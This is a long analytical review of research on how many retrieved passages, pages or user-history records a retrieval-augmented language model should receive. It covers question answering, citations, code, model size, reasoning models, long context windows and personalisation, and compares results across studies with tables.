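The recommendation is based on McNemar's test, which compares two settings on the same questions. The test uses only the questions that one setting got right and the other got wrong, and measures whether the split is too uneven to be chance. Zhao and colleagues applied it to each pair of neighbouring k values and adjusted for the number of comparisons. They found a significant gain in 21 of the 27 steps up to k = 10, but in only 2 of the 30 steps beyond it. Llama 2 had a significant loss of 2.6 points on HotpotQA between k = 3 and k = 5, although the paper's summary of the tests lists this step as an improvement.

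Comparing only neighbouring values of k can miss a slow rise in accuracy. From k = 10 to k = 40, GPT-4o-mini gained 2.5 points on Natural Questions, 2.4 on TriviaQA and 3.0 on HotpotQA. Each gain is at least as large as the one from k = 5 to k = 10, which was statistically significant, so a comparison of 10 with 40 might well have been significant too. The 30 extra passages add about 4,500 tokens to every prompt, so 5 to 10 is a sensible starting point for a developer who pays by the token. A developer who mainly wants accuracy from a reader like GPT-4o-mini should test higher values.

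### Single facts, several facts and lists

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that extra items keep helping for longer when a question needs two facts rather than one. By k = 10, GPT-4o-mini had made 73% of its total gain on HotpotQA, compared with 72% on TriviaQA and 81% on Natural Questions. They note that recall levelled off after about 10 passages on all three sets. In the MultiHop-RAG test, by contrast, the retriever was still finding missing facts at k = 200, and accuracy was still rising. The best number of items depends on how far down the ranking the needed facts lie, which the number of facts predicts only roughly.

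When a question has several answers scattered over different passages, as in QAMPARI, each new relevant passage can add an answer. In the sweep by Leto and colleagues, Mistral did best on QAMPARI at k = 20 with either retriever. ASQA questions also have several answers, but Mistral did best on them at k = 10.

Leto and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, and report that it did best with 4 or 5 documents on ASQA and Natural Questions and with 10 on QAMPARI. Their detailed figures support this for ASQA, where the score with ColBERT was 36.8% at k = 4 and 35.0% at k = 10, but not for Natural Questions, where the score rose from 49.2% at k = 5 to 53.4% at k = 10 with BGE and stayed at about 59% with ColBERT. Llama 2's results above k = 10 are unusable because several rows for k = 20 and k = 100 match Mistral's to the last digit, which must be a copying error. Its best number on QAMPARI could therefore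 be higher than 10.

Even within this study, the values of k are hard to compare across tasks. The ASQA and QAMPARI tests used a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages, while the Natural Questions tests used one split into 112 million. The passages in the second copy are probably much shorter, so 20 of them may contain less text than 10 from the first.

A single passage can also be worse than none. Mistral scored 46.7% on Natural Questions with no documents and 37.9% with BGE's top passage. It needed four passages to do better than with none. BGE found only 7% of the gold passages at k = 1, so the model was usually reading a distractor. Across the three tasks and the retrievers tested, the median rank of a gold passage was between 7 and 13. A developer who tried only k = 1 and k = 2 and saw no benefit could wrongly conclude that retrieval doesn't help.

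### Answers with citations

Leto and colleagues also asked the models to cite the documents behind each statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited documents support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are needed for that support. The table shows Mistral's scores with ColBERT, in percent.

| k | ASQA: answers found | ASQA: citation recall | ASQA: citation precision | QAMPARI: answers found | QAMPARI: citation recall | QAMPARI: citation precision |
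|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 | 56.8 | **69.6** | 16.6 | **45.4** | **50.4** |
| 5 | 40.0 | **66.0** | 63.9 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| 10 | **41.6** | 61.8 | 57.0 | 29.8 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 40.6 | 58.5 | 51.3 | **30.6** | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Five documents are an easy compromise on ASQA because they give the best citation recall, and correctness is less than two points lower than with ten. QAMPARI has no good compromise, because at the k where the model finds the most answers, almost none of them are properly supported.

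Document quality does not seem to explain the decline on QAMPARI. When Leto and colleagues supplied only five gold documents, citation recall was 23.2%, about the same as with five retrieved documents. Mistral may have trouble attaching citations to the items in a list, and more trouble as the number of documents grows. The scores also measure only whether the cited document supports the statement, not whether the statement is correct, so a wrong answer copied from a distractor and properly cited gets a full score.

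With BGE on Natural Questions, citation recall and correctness both kept improving up to k = 20. With ColBERT, citation recall was highest at k = 2. When a retriever ranks good evidence first, a short prompt can produce well-cited answers, but a weaker retriever has to supply more documents before the model has anything worth citing.

### Questions that need reasoning

The CompactDS developers tested whether retrieval helps with hard exam questions, where the difficulty lies in reasoning rather than recalling a fact. Many researchers had believed it did little for such questions. The developers used five question sets, including MMLU Pro, which offers ten choices per question, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the reader.

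Average accuracy rose from 48.3% with no retrieval to 54.1% at k = 3 and 55.1% at k = 10, so the first three passages accounted for most of the gain. Between k = 3 and k = 10, accuracy rose 4.0 points on MMLU Pro but fell 1.3 points on AGI Eval, a collection of questions from admission tests and similar exams.

Accuracy levelled off around k = 10 on all five sets. It fell sharply on GPQA and MATH, the two sets where the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, and the developers blame this fall on blank replies. If blank replies caused most of the fall, the extra passages may not have harmed the model's reasoning, and changing the prompt or retrying after a blank reply could raise the best k.

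Useful material remained beyond the tenth passage. In one test, the developers used the correct answers to pick, from the top 100 passages, the three that most raised the model's probability of answering correctly. With those three, accuracy on MMLU Pro reached 63.1%, ten points higher than with the retriever's top ten. No real system could select passages this way, and some of the chosen passages may have made the model more likely to pick the right option without supporting it. Still, the result suggests that accuracy peaks near 10 passages because the system is poor at separating helpful passages from unhelpful ones, not because there are too few helpful ones.

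### Code

For code, Zhao and colleagues retrieved documentation for functions in Python libraries such as pandas and NumPy. The problems came from CoNaLa, DS1000 and PNE (Pandas_Numpy_Eval). Solutions are typically one line long in CoNaLa, nearly as short in PNE, and 5.5 lines long on average in DS1000. They used CodeLlama 13B instead of Llama 2.

The best number of retrieved documents (k) ranged from 1 to 16 or more, depending on the model and the problems. On CoNaLa, scores stayed flat within wide margins of error. On PNE, both GPT models did significantly better with more documents than with one, while CodeLlama improved and then got worse as k grew. On DS1000, GPT-4o-mini dropped from about 45% to 35% as k grew. The paper calls this decline significant in one place but says elsewhere that the changes on DS1000 are not significant.

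Zhao and colleagues attribute the flat curves to the retriever, whose recall on CoNaLa and DS1000 stopped rising early and stayed low. Another of their experiments suggests that better recall would not have helped much. They varied the share of the gold documents that GPT-4o-mini received and replaced the rest with distractors. They also reported the lowest share at which the model did better than with no documents, which gives a range for its score without documents. The table shows these figures alongside the model's accuracy with ordinary search results, all in percent.

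| Task | No gold documents | All gold documents | Ordinary search results | No documents at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27.3 | 78.7 | 60.2 | 48.6–59.2 |
| HotpotQA | 23.9 | 73.0 | 49.4 | 35.7–45.8 |
| TriviaQA | 64.2 | 90.5 | 84.1 | 84.9–90.5 |
| CoNaLa | 35.7 | 59.5 | 41.7 | 54.8–59.5 |
| DS1000 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 43.9 | 45.9–49.0 |
| PNE | 76.0 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 78.4–79.6 |

Going from none of the gold documents to all of them adds 51 points on Natural Questions but fewer than 6 on DS1000. If the gain is roughly proportional to recall, finding another tenth of the gold documents would add about 5 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 on DS1000. In a test of 200 problems, 0.6 points is about one problem, so a sweep of this size would look flat whether extra documentation was slightly useful or slightly harmful.

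In the last two columns, GPT-4o-mini did worse on all three code sets with ordinary search results than with no documents. For this model and these familiar libraries, the best k may be zero, a value the sweeps did not include. The same applies to TriviaQA at k = 10, the setting in the table. Its questions are mostly about well-known people and things, so the model can already answer many of them without documents.

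Even correct documentation can make generated code worse. In one CoNaLa problem, the task was to compute the date seven days ago. Given the right documents, the model called the functions they described but didn't import the module containing them. Without documents, it wrote a working program. On 12.6% of the PNE problems, CodeLlama failed with gold documents but succeeded without any, and overall it never did better with documentation than without. A coding model has to combine what it reads into a program that runs, whereas a question-answering model can often copy its answer from a passage.

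These results may not carry over to private or newly released libraries. Documentation can help a model much more when a function was absent from its training data, and Zhao and colleagues expect retrieval to be more useful for such libraries. They also left out tasks where the retrieved items are similar programs or other files from the same project, so the best k for an assistant working in a company's own code is still unknown.

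### What the retriever changes

Leto and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a better retriever can lower the best k. On Natural Questions, Mistral did best at k = 20 with BGE and at k = 10 with ColBERT. ColBERT found 12% of the gold passages at k = 1, compared with BGE's 7%, but by k = 100 BGE was finding slightly more.

Recall doesn't fully explain the difference. From k = 10 to k = 20, recall rose by 7.6 points with BGE and 6.0 with ColBERT, yet accuracy rose by 4.4 points with BGE and fell by 1.6 with ColBERT. ColBERT's later passages may have been more misleading, which would fit the finding by Jin and colleagues that stronger retrievers supply more harmful distractors. On ASQA and QAMPARI, Mistral's best k was the same with both retrievers, so upgrading the retriever doesn't always change the best k.

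CompactDS is a milder example. With only a fast, approximate search, retrieving 10 items instead of 3 raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. When a stronger model reordered the results, the same change added 1.0 point.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the best range does not depend on the retriever. When they repeated their sweep on GPT-4o-mini with BM25 and MiniLM, question-answering accuracy again rose quickly up to k = 5 and flattened around 10. The two findings are compatible because GPT-4o-mini kept improving slowly up to k = 40 in their main test, so it had no clear peak that changing the retriever could shift, whereas Mistral did.

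The best number can be as low as one. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Killingback, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phones and other small devices that compresses each passage into 16 or 32 vectors and uses the same vectors for searching and reading. In tests during development, the models generally did best with only the top passage, and adding more generally made their answers worse.

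Several features of this system favour a small k. Killingback and colleagues trained its retriever on questions from the same datasets they used for testing, so the top passage is more likely to be right. The readers are also small, with 135 million or 1 billion parameters, and receive only a compressed version of each passage.

A system that retrieves only one passage depends heavily on how well its retriever ranks passages. Killingback and colleagues gave a reader based on the 1-billion-parameter model one compressed passage for each question from Natural Questions. Exact match was 14.4% when BM25 chose the passage and 24.7% when ColBERT did. The uncompressed model scored 14.2% with no passage, so BM25's top result helped this reader very little. A developer who has to use BM25 therefore has more reason to try several passages.

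### How reliable are these optima?

The lowest optimum in the table, k = 3 in Muthyam's experiment, is probably an artefact. FLAN-T5-base, a small model, was limited to 512 tokens, and the prompt put the passages before the question. If the passages took up too many tokens, the software may have cut off the end of the prompt, including the question. That could explain why F1 fell after k = 3 although Hit@k kept rising, a pattern that would also appear if the extra text made the model's answers worse. Muthyam mentions truncation as a possible cause.

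Results for individual chunk sizes make this explanation more likely:

- With 120-token chunks, F1 fell from .56 at k = 3 to .24 at k = 5, even though the answer was in the prompt more often.
- With 140-token chunks, F1 was .32 at k = 4 but .52 at k = 5, a recovery that distraction cannot easily explain.
- With 80-token chunks, five of which take up only 400 tokens, k = 5 beat k = 2 by .52 to .42, even though Muthyam had replaced about a fifth of the retrieved chunks with random ones.

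Chance is a more general problem. Suppose changing k alters whether the answer is correct on 10% of n questions. The difference in accuracy between the two settings then has a standard error of about √(0.10/n). To be significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must be at least about twice the standard error, or 1.4 points with 2,000 questions, 2.8 with 500 and 6.2 with 100. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gained between 1.5 and 3.0 points from k = 5 to k = 10. They could detect gains of that size with 2,000 questions per set, but would probably have missed them with 100.

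Small samples can also create a peak where none exists. Suppose eight values of k are equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each one on a different random set of 500 questions. On average, the highest of the eight scores will be about 3 points above the true value. These studies use the same questions for every k, so an easy or hard set affects all the scores alike. This reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

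On ASQA with BGE, Mistral scored 37.6% at k = 5, 38.7% at k = 10 and 38.1% at k = 20. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the best k can only be placed somewhere between 5 and 20. At k = 100 the score was 32.8%, a drop too large to put down to chance.

The choice of prompt can matter more than k. Zhao and colleagues ran their sweeps with a plain instruction and no worked examples. When they added worked examples to the DS1000 prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 43.9% to 22.9%, about twice its drop over the whole range of k. On CoNaLa, the same change raised its score from 41.7% to 50.0%. The best k for one prompt may therefore not be the best for another. Most of the readers in these sweeps are also now several generations old.

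## Do larger and newer models cope better with more items?

Most of the readers in those sweeps date from 2023 or 2024, so a developer using a 2026 model may wonder whether k still matters. A new model can differ from an old one in number of parameters, training and context window (the longest prompt it accepts). Companies usually improve all three at once, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

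### Size within a model family

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 existing test sets. Three test question answering with retrieval: MultiHop-RAG, MuSiQue and SealQA (hard questions for models that search). The others cover reasoning, tool use and behaviour such as social bias. Models answered each question with no distractors, and then with random documents, an unrelated chat history or hard negatives. The hard negatives came from the original datasets for the retrieval sets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for most of the others.

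Lee and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to isolate the effect of size. Distractors generally lowered the larger models' scores less. The clearest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the 14-billion and 32-billion models scored almost the same. A medium-sized model may therefore handle a longer list better than a very small one, but these results give less reason to expect much further improvement from an even larger model.

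Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *Better and Worse with Scale* that size can also help a model with one kind of distracting text and hurt it with another. They studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a language model to favour any word that has already appeared in its prompt. They had models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" after a short text containing a wrong answer, and measured how much the text raised that answer's logit. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

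In seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the increase roughly followed a power law, a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. If b is negative, larger models are less affected.

| Text in front of the sentence | Example | b | Effect of doubling the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to the question | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | 20% smaller increase |
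| Related fact | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.14 | 9% smaller |
| Irrelevant fact | "The water is warm." | +0.09 | 7% larger |
| Random word | "Calculator." | +0.22 | 16% larger |

Pythia, a second model family, showed the same pattern. Retrievers mostly return related text, so the result for related facts matters most here, and it favours larger models. Kukreja and colleagues think that larger models are better at suppressing text that conflicts with what they learned in training. If so, larger models could also be more likely to suppress correct, updated facts.

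The stronger copying of irrelevant words may have little effect on answers. The logit of a random word rose by 0.82 in the smallest model and by 1.97 in the largest, which multiplies the word's odds by about 2 and 7 respectively. But a model would probably still never name "Calculator" as the capital of Germany, because the word is so unlikely to begin with. The experiment measured logits, not wrong answers, and it used very short texts and models from 2023.

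Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) made a small comparison using real retrieved documents in *Memory Decoder at Scale*. The paper is mainly about a separate model that stores knowledge in its parameters, but they also ran ordinary retrieval as a baseline, with three documents and with five. The table shows average scores over tasks in biology, law and finance.

| Reader | No documents | 3 documents | 5 documents |
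|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 15.65 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.84 | 24.58 | 24.77 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.31 | 27.10 | 26.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.00 | 31.14 | 31.81 |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.90 | 31.39 | 31.63 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 19.57 | 20.65 | 18.90 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 18.67 | 20.24 | 20.30 |

Five documents beat three in 11 of the 21 combinations of reader model and field. Only two of the seven readers did better with the same number of documents in all three fields. The 0.6-billion-parameter model did better with three, and the 8-billion-parameter model did better with five. This difference could be chance rather than an effect of size. If the better number were random in each field, each reader would have a one-in-four chance of getting the same result in all three, so we would expect about two of the seven to do so.

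The clearest difference in the table is between two readers of the same size, OLMo-2 and the newer OLMo-3. Going from three documents to five turned a small benefit from retrieval into a small loss for OLMo-2, mostly because its finance score fell by 5 points, while OLMo-3's results barely changed.

### Reasoning models

Many models released since 2025 write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help them reject a misleading passage. Lee and colleagues tested seven of these models. The table gives each model's simple average score across the three retrieval sets.

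| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64.8 | 58.1 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.4 |

All seven models were much less accurate with hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without distractors but fourth with hard negatives, so a model's accuracy on clean prompts is a poor predictor of how well it handles a long list of search results.

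Lee and colleagues report losses of up to 80%, but they averaged the 11 test sets using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The largest loss was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With the arithmetic mean, its loss is 45%.

Some individual scores are also doubtful. With hard negatives, Qwen3-30B scored 28% on MultiHop-RAG in the main results, but 61% as the untrained baseline in a later experiment that apparently used the same model and distractors. On MuSiQue, the two scores were 22% and 47%.

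Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and found that with hard negatives the longer answers were less accurate. A model may write more when hard negatives mislead it, so the extra length may be a result of the error rather than its cause. In another test, the models' uncertainty about their own output rose steadily as the number of hard negatives increased from zero to ten.

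Training can make a model more robust without making it larger. Lee and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers and for picking out the helpful information in a noisy prompt. With hard negatives, this training raised Qwen3-4B's harmonic mean from 24.6 to 33.4, but its scores on the three retrieval sets rose by only 3 to 4 points each.

### The newest models on long documents

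In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,452 questions about PDF documents. The items are page images, and people had marked the pages that contain the evidence. Chart questions use single-page documents. The documents for the other questions average 102 pages, and the marked pages typically make up less than 2% of a document.

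Each model answered with only the gold pages, with the three pages a retriever ranked highest, and with all the pages. A model judge gave each answer full, half or no credit. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Model | Gold pages | Top 3 pages | All pages | Change from top 3 to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 74.9 | 78.9 | +4.0 |
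| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 | −3.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6 | 60.8 | 56.6 | −4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 51.7 | 46.1 | −5.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 | −8.8 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 | −13.3 |

Only the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra clearly did better with all the pages than with only the gold pages. Newer models did not always improve. Meta's MUSE Glimmer 30B, another 2026 model, matched Gemini 2.5 Pro with only the gold pages, but its performance fell the most with all the pages.

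Sourati and colleagues put all of a document's pages in one prompt only if there were eight or fewer. They split longer documents into batches and had the models combine what they found in each. The test therefore measures how well a model gathers evidence over several readings, and its results may reveal little about how well a model handles 100 pages in one prompt.

This procedure can also change scores for reasons unrelated to the number of pages. In a separate run, GPT-5.4 scored 6.6 points lower on chart questions with all pages than with the top three. Chart documents have only one page, so the model had the same evidence both times. Most of the drop must therefore come from something else, such as the instructions. On table questions, the model scored 3.8 points higher with all pages.

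The advantage of the strongest models is clearer without the chart questions. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra gained 5 to 8 points when given all pages of documents with up to 100 pages. For longer documents, they gained 1.6 to 3.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 11.5.

### What an extra page costs and what a missing page costs

Sourati and colleagues also split the questions by whether the top three pages included every gold page, and measured how far each model fell below its own score with gold pages alone. When all the gold pages were included, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points. This is a drop in g, the accuracy with the evidence present, because the only change was the extra pages. When at least one gold page was missing, the same models lost 35 to 39 points.

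Those figures help estimate the effect of a flaw in the main comparison. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra received their three pages from the retriever ColPali, and the other six models received theirs from ColQwen2. Leaving out chart questions, ColPali's top three contained 82.9% of the gold pages and ColQwen2's contained 88.3%. ColPali therefore lowered the newest models' scores with three pages and exaggerated their gain from reading all pages. If about 5% more questions had had their evidence, and each was worth about 34 points, the scores with three pages would have been a little over one point higher. All three models would probably still have gained from all pages, but GPT-6 Astra's lead would have been small.

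By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9, even when the three pages included every gold page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but gave a wrong value from it. Both conditions used the same prompt and image resolution, and Sourati and colleagues conclude that the extra pages interfered with reading.

Something besides distraction may have contributed to the Gemini models' losses. Questions with complete evidence made up about 85% of the sample and accounted for 83% to 88% of these models' total loss, so the models lost about as much per question when they had every gold page as when one was missing. If they could read the pages reliably, they should have lost far more when a page was missing, as the Claude models did. The interface that passes several images to the Gemini models might be the cause, and Gemini 4 may not behave in the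 same way.

### Longer context windows

A model may accept a long prompt without using it well. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Portes and colleagues (2024) at Databricks, a data and AI company, tested 20 models with 2,000 to 128,000 tokens of retrieved text, and more where a model allowed it. Retrieving more documents often helped, but only a handful of the newest models kept their accuracy consistent above 64,000 tokens. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B began to decline after 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window.

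Those models are now old, but newer models still can't always use all the text they accept. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put up to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, in a single prompt. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, BlockSearch, to reply with the code number of the document that answers the question. They compared it with MSA-4B, a larger model built for very long prompts, and with a dense retriever made from the same base model as BlockSearch. The table shows how often each picked the right document for questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries.

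| Documents | BlockSearch | MSA-4B | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.2% |

MSA-4B found the right document for only 16% of these questions at full length, despite a near-perfect score on a needle-in-a-haystack test. This is another sign that such tests are too easy.

Gollapudi and colleagues blame much of BlockSearch's collapse on attention dilution. In one layer of the model, the gold document's share of the attention output fell from .91 to .01 as the number of documents grew. A simplified example shows how this can happen even if no distractor ever scores higher than the evidence. Suppose the gold document's attention score is higher by Δ than the score of each of N distractors. Its share of the attention is then

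1 / (1 + N e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 5, the relevant item gets .37 of the attention when there are 256 distractors, but only .015 when there are 10,000. The 10,000 distractors together get the rest, even though each gets very little.

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with log N, so that the gold document's lead widens as the list gets longer. In the example, a factor that equals 1 at 256 distractors would be 1.66 at 10,000, and the gold document's share would be .29 instead of .015. Gollapudi and colleagues combined this kind of scaling with a method that limits attention to a subset of documents. At 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 20.0%, about level with the dense retriever.

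The dense retriever itself fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, although it scores each document separately and so cannot be affected by attention dilution. The larger collections also contained more of each question's hard negatives. Gollapudi and colleagues chose 24 hard negatives for each question, then made the smaller collections by keeping all the gold documents and a random selection of the rest. With 500 documents, only about a quarter of the questions would have had even one of their own hard negatives in the prompt, whereas with 10,000 every question had all 24. These confusable documents may therefore account for most of the decline, and dilution for the gap between BlockSearch and the dense retriever.

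BlockSearch is also tiny and was trained with only 256 documents at a time, so its failure at 10,000 documents does not imply that a leading model would struggle with 50 passages. It does show that a prompt can fit in the context window and still contain far too many items for the model to use.

### When the average rises but some answers get worse

An average can hide how often changing k turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) looked at individual questions. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA. The prompts contained 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved with BM25 or a dense retriever, and they tried three different orders of the paragraphs.

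Cao and colleagues defined three scores:

- The no-degradation rate is how often an answer with retrieval is at least as good as the model's answer without it.
- Retrieval size robustness is how often an answer is at least as good as the answers at every smaller k.
- Retrieval order robustness measures how little the results change when the same paragraphs appear in a different order.

For example, a model that answers correctly with 5 paragraphs, wrongly with 10, and correctly with 25 or more fails one of the five size comparisons. A model that answers correctly with 5 but wrongly with every larger number fails all five.

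Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. In fewer than one comparison in ten, those two models got a question wrong that they had got right with a shorter list. For the other models, it was fewer than one in five.

These rates overstate robustness, because a question that a model never answers correctly counts as perfectly robust. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly for at least one value of k and has a size robustness of 90%. All the failures come from that 70%, so the model fails about one in seven of the comparisons on those questions.

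The same feature can make larger models look worse. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher overall robustness score than Llama 3.1 70B, mainly because of its higher no-degradation rate. The larger model answers more questions correctly without retrieval, so it has more correct answers to lose. Such losses can be serious. Mistral Large beat o3-mini without retrieval, but with retrieval it did worse than both o3-mini and its own score without it. It lost the right answer on about 14% of the questions.

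For most models, average accuracy still rose as the number of paragraphs (k) increased. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers need not worry much about finding the best k and can keep adding documents until the prompt is full, if their budget allows. They also calculated that if a system could always keep the best answer from the current or any smaller k, accuracy for Mistral Large and GPT-4o would have risen much more than it did. Part of that extra gain would come from having several tries, since a model's answers can vary even when the prompts are nearly identical.

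Having the model draft an answer from memory before it read the paragraphs made the results more consistent but also seemed to limit how much retrieval could help. Asking the model to pick out the relevant paragraphs first did not consistently improve robustness.

### Does a capable model make the choice of k unimportant?

There is good evidence that strong models tolerate more items. GPT-5 did best on MultiHop-RAG at k = 200, the largest value tested, and the newest models on VELD-QA did better with whole documents than with three pages. For such models, retrieving too little is usually the worse mistake, because a missing page lowers accuracy about ten times as much as some extra pages do.

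But even a small loss applies to every question whose evidence is already in the short list. Suppose a longer list lowers accuracy by 3 points on those questions and raises it by 34 points on questions whose evidence only the longer list contains, roughly the figures for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. If the short list covers 80% of the questions, the longer list must cover another 7% to make up for the loss (0.80 × 3 / 34). If the short list covers 95%, the longer list must cover another 8%, but only 5% are left. So even these models can do better with a short list when the retriever is very good.

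Price is another reason to choose k carefully. With GPT-5.4, reading all the pages cost about ten times as much as reading three and gave a slightly lower score. Developers who use small reader models, on a phone for example, have even more reason to take care, because distractors lower small models' scores the most.

The VELD-QA comparison leaves out the page counts a developer would be most likely to choose. On questions about longer documents, ColPali's top three pages contained 83% of the gold pages, its top five 91%, and its top ten 95%. By the same rough arithmetic, going from three pages to ten would add about 4 points for the strongest models, minus any accuracy lost to the seven extra pages. Ten pages might therefore give much of the benefit of reading the whole document at a fraction of the price, but none of the nine models was tested with ten pages.

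## How many items from a user's history help a personalised model?

A retriever can search one user's history instead of an encyclopedia. It ranks the records in the user's profile by how well they match a new request, and the program adds the top k to the prompt. The language model can then follow that user's habits without training a separate model for each user.

### A prompt with four past reviews

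Park (2026), in *MoF*, gives an example prompt for predicting how many stars a person gave a product. It starts with four of the person's earlier five-star reviews, each introduced by its rating ("5 is the score for"). One review praises a book's characters, another its "tensions and surprises", and two mention God's plan. The prompt then gives a new review, about a story of love and forgiveness, and asks for a score from 1 to 5.

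Each of the four records is a sample of the person's habits rather than a gold passage that contains the answer. Many other records from the same profile would probably work just as well.

A record can help by supplying words, showing a style or revealing a consistent preference. A researcher's earlier paper on the same topic may contain words that belong in the next title. A journalist's old headlines show a style, as in "Rosé Chocolate Exists, And We've Officially Gone Too Far". In another of Park's examples, two people tag the same film, and the system predicts "based on a book" for one and "comedy" for the other because of how they tagged earlier films.

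### The LaMP tasks

Most research on this question uses *LaMP*, which has seven tasks. In three, the model chooses an answer: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a person will give a film, or how many stars a reviewer will give. In the other four, it writes a news headline, a research paper title, an email subject line, or a tweet in the user's style.

The usual scores for the writing tasks are ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which compare the output with what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, much like F1 in question answering. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

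The table shows results for FLAN-T5-base, a small model the researchers trained on each task. Contriever retrieved the similar record. The last column uses settings tuned on separate data.

| Task and score | Average records per user | No record | One random record of the user's | One similar record | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, accuracy | 91 | .518 | .598 | .688 | .734 |
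| Film tag, accuracy | 159 | .468 | .497 | .536 | .556 |
| Star rating, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 188 | .275 | .284 | .248 | .246 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 287 | .153 | .162 | .173 | .186 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 90 | .418 | .409 | .431 | .450 |
| Email subject, ROUGE-1 | 81 | .379 | .486 | .572 | .587 |
| Tweet, ROUGE-1 | 18 | .509 | .514 | .524 | .528 |

Increasing k, the number of records retrieved, improved the results on most tasks. But in the table, one similar record already provides more than half of the benefit on every task except paper titles. For email subjects, a single record chosen by BM25 scored .586, almost the same as the tuned settings.

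The model could read only 512 tokens, which a few product reviews can fill, so the experiment could not test long lists in a single prompt. The researchers also tried Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads each record separately, with 16 records. Fusion-in-Decoder beat the tuned prompt on all three choice tasks and lost to it on all four writing tasks. The two systems also differ in design, so the number of records may not explain these results.

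### Whose records, and which part of them?

A past record might help simply because it is a good example of the task, whoever wrote it. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, using six LaMP tasks and, again, FLAN-T5-base. They gave the model one record from either the user or other people, chosen either at random or by similarity to the request.

Similar records from the user improved results on almost every task, while similar records from other people improved results only on film tags and paper titles and worsened them on the other four. For paper titles, another author's work on the same subject may supply useful words that raise the ROUGE score.

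The benefit of retrieving similar records from the user's own history grew on all six tasks as the number of records rose from 1 to 4. Performance often fell with more than four, which Wu and colleagues attribute to noise. The 512-token limit may also be responsible, since they report that complete records often did not fit in the prompt and that truncating them lowered the scores substantially.

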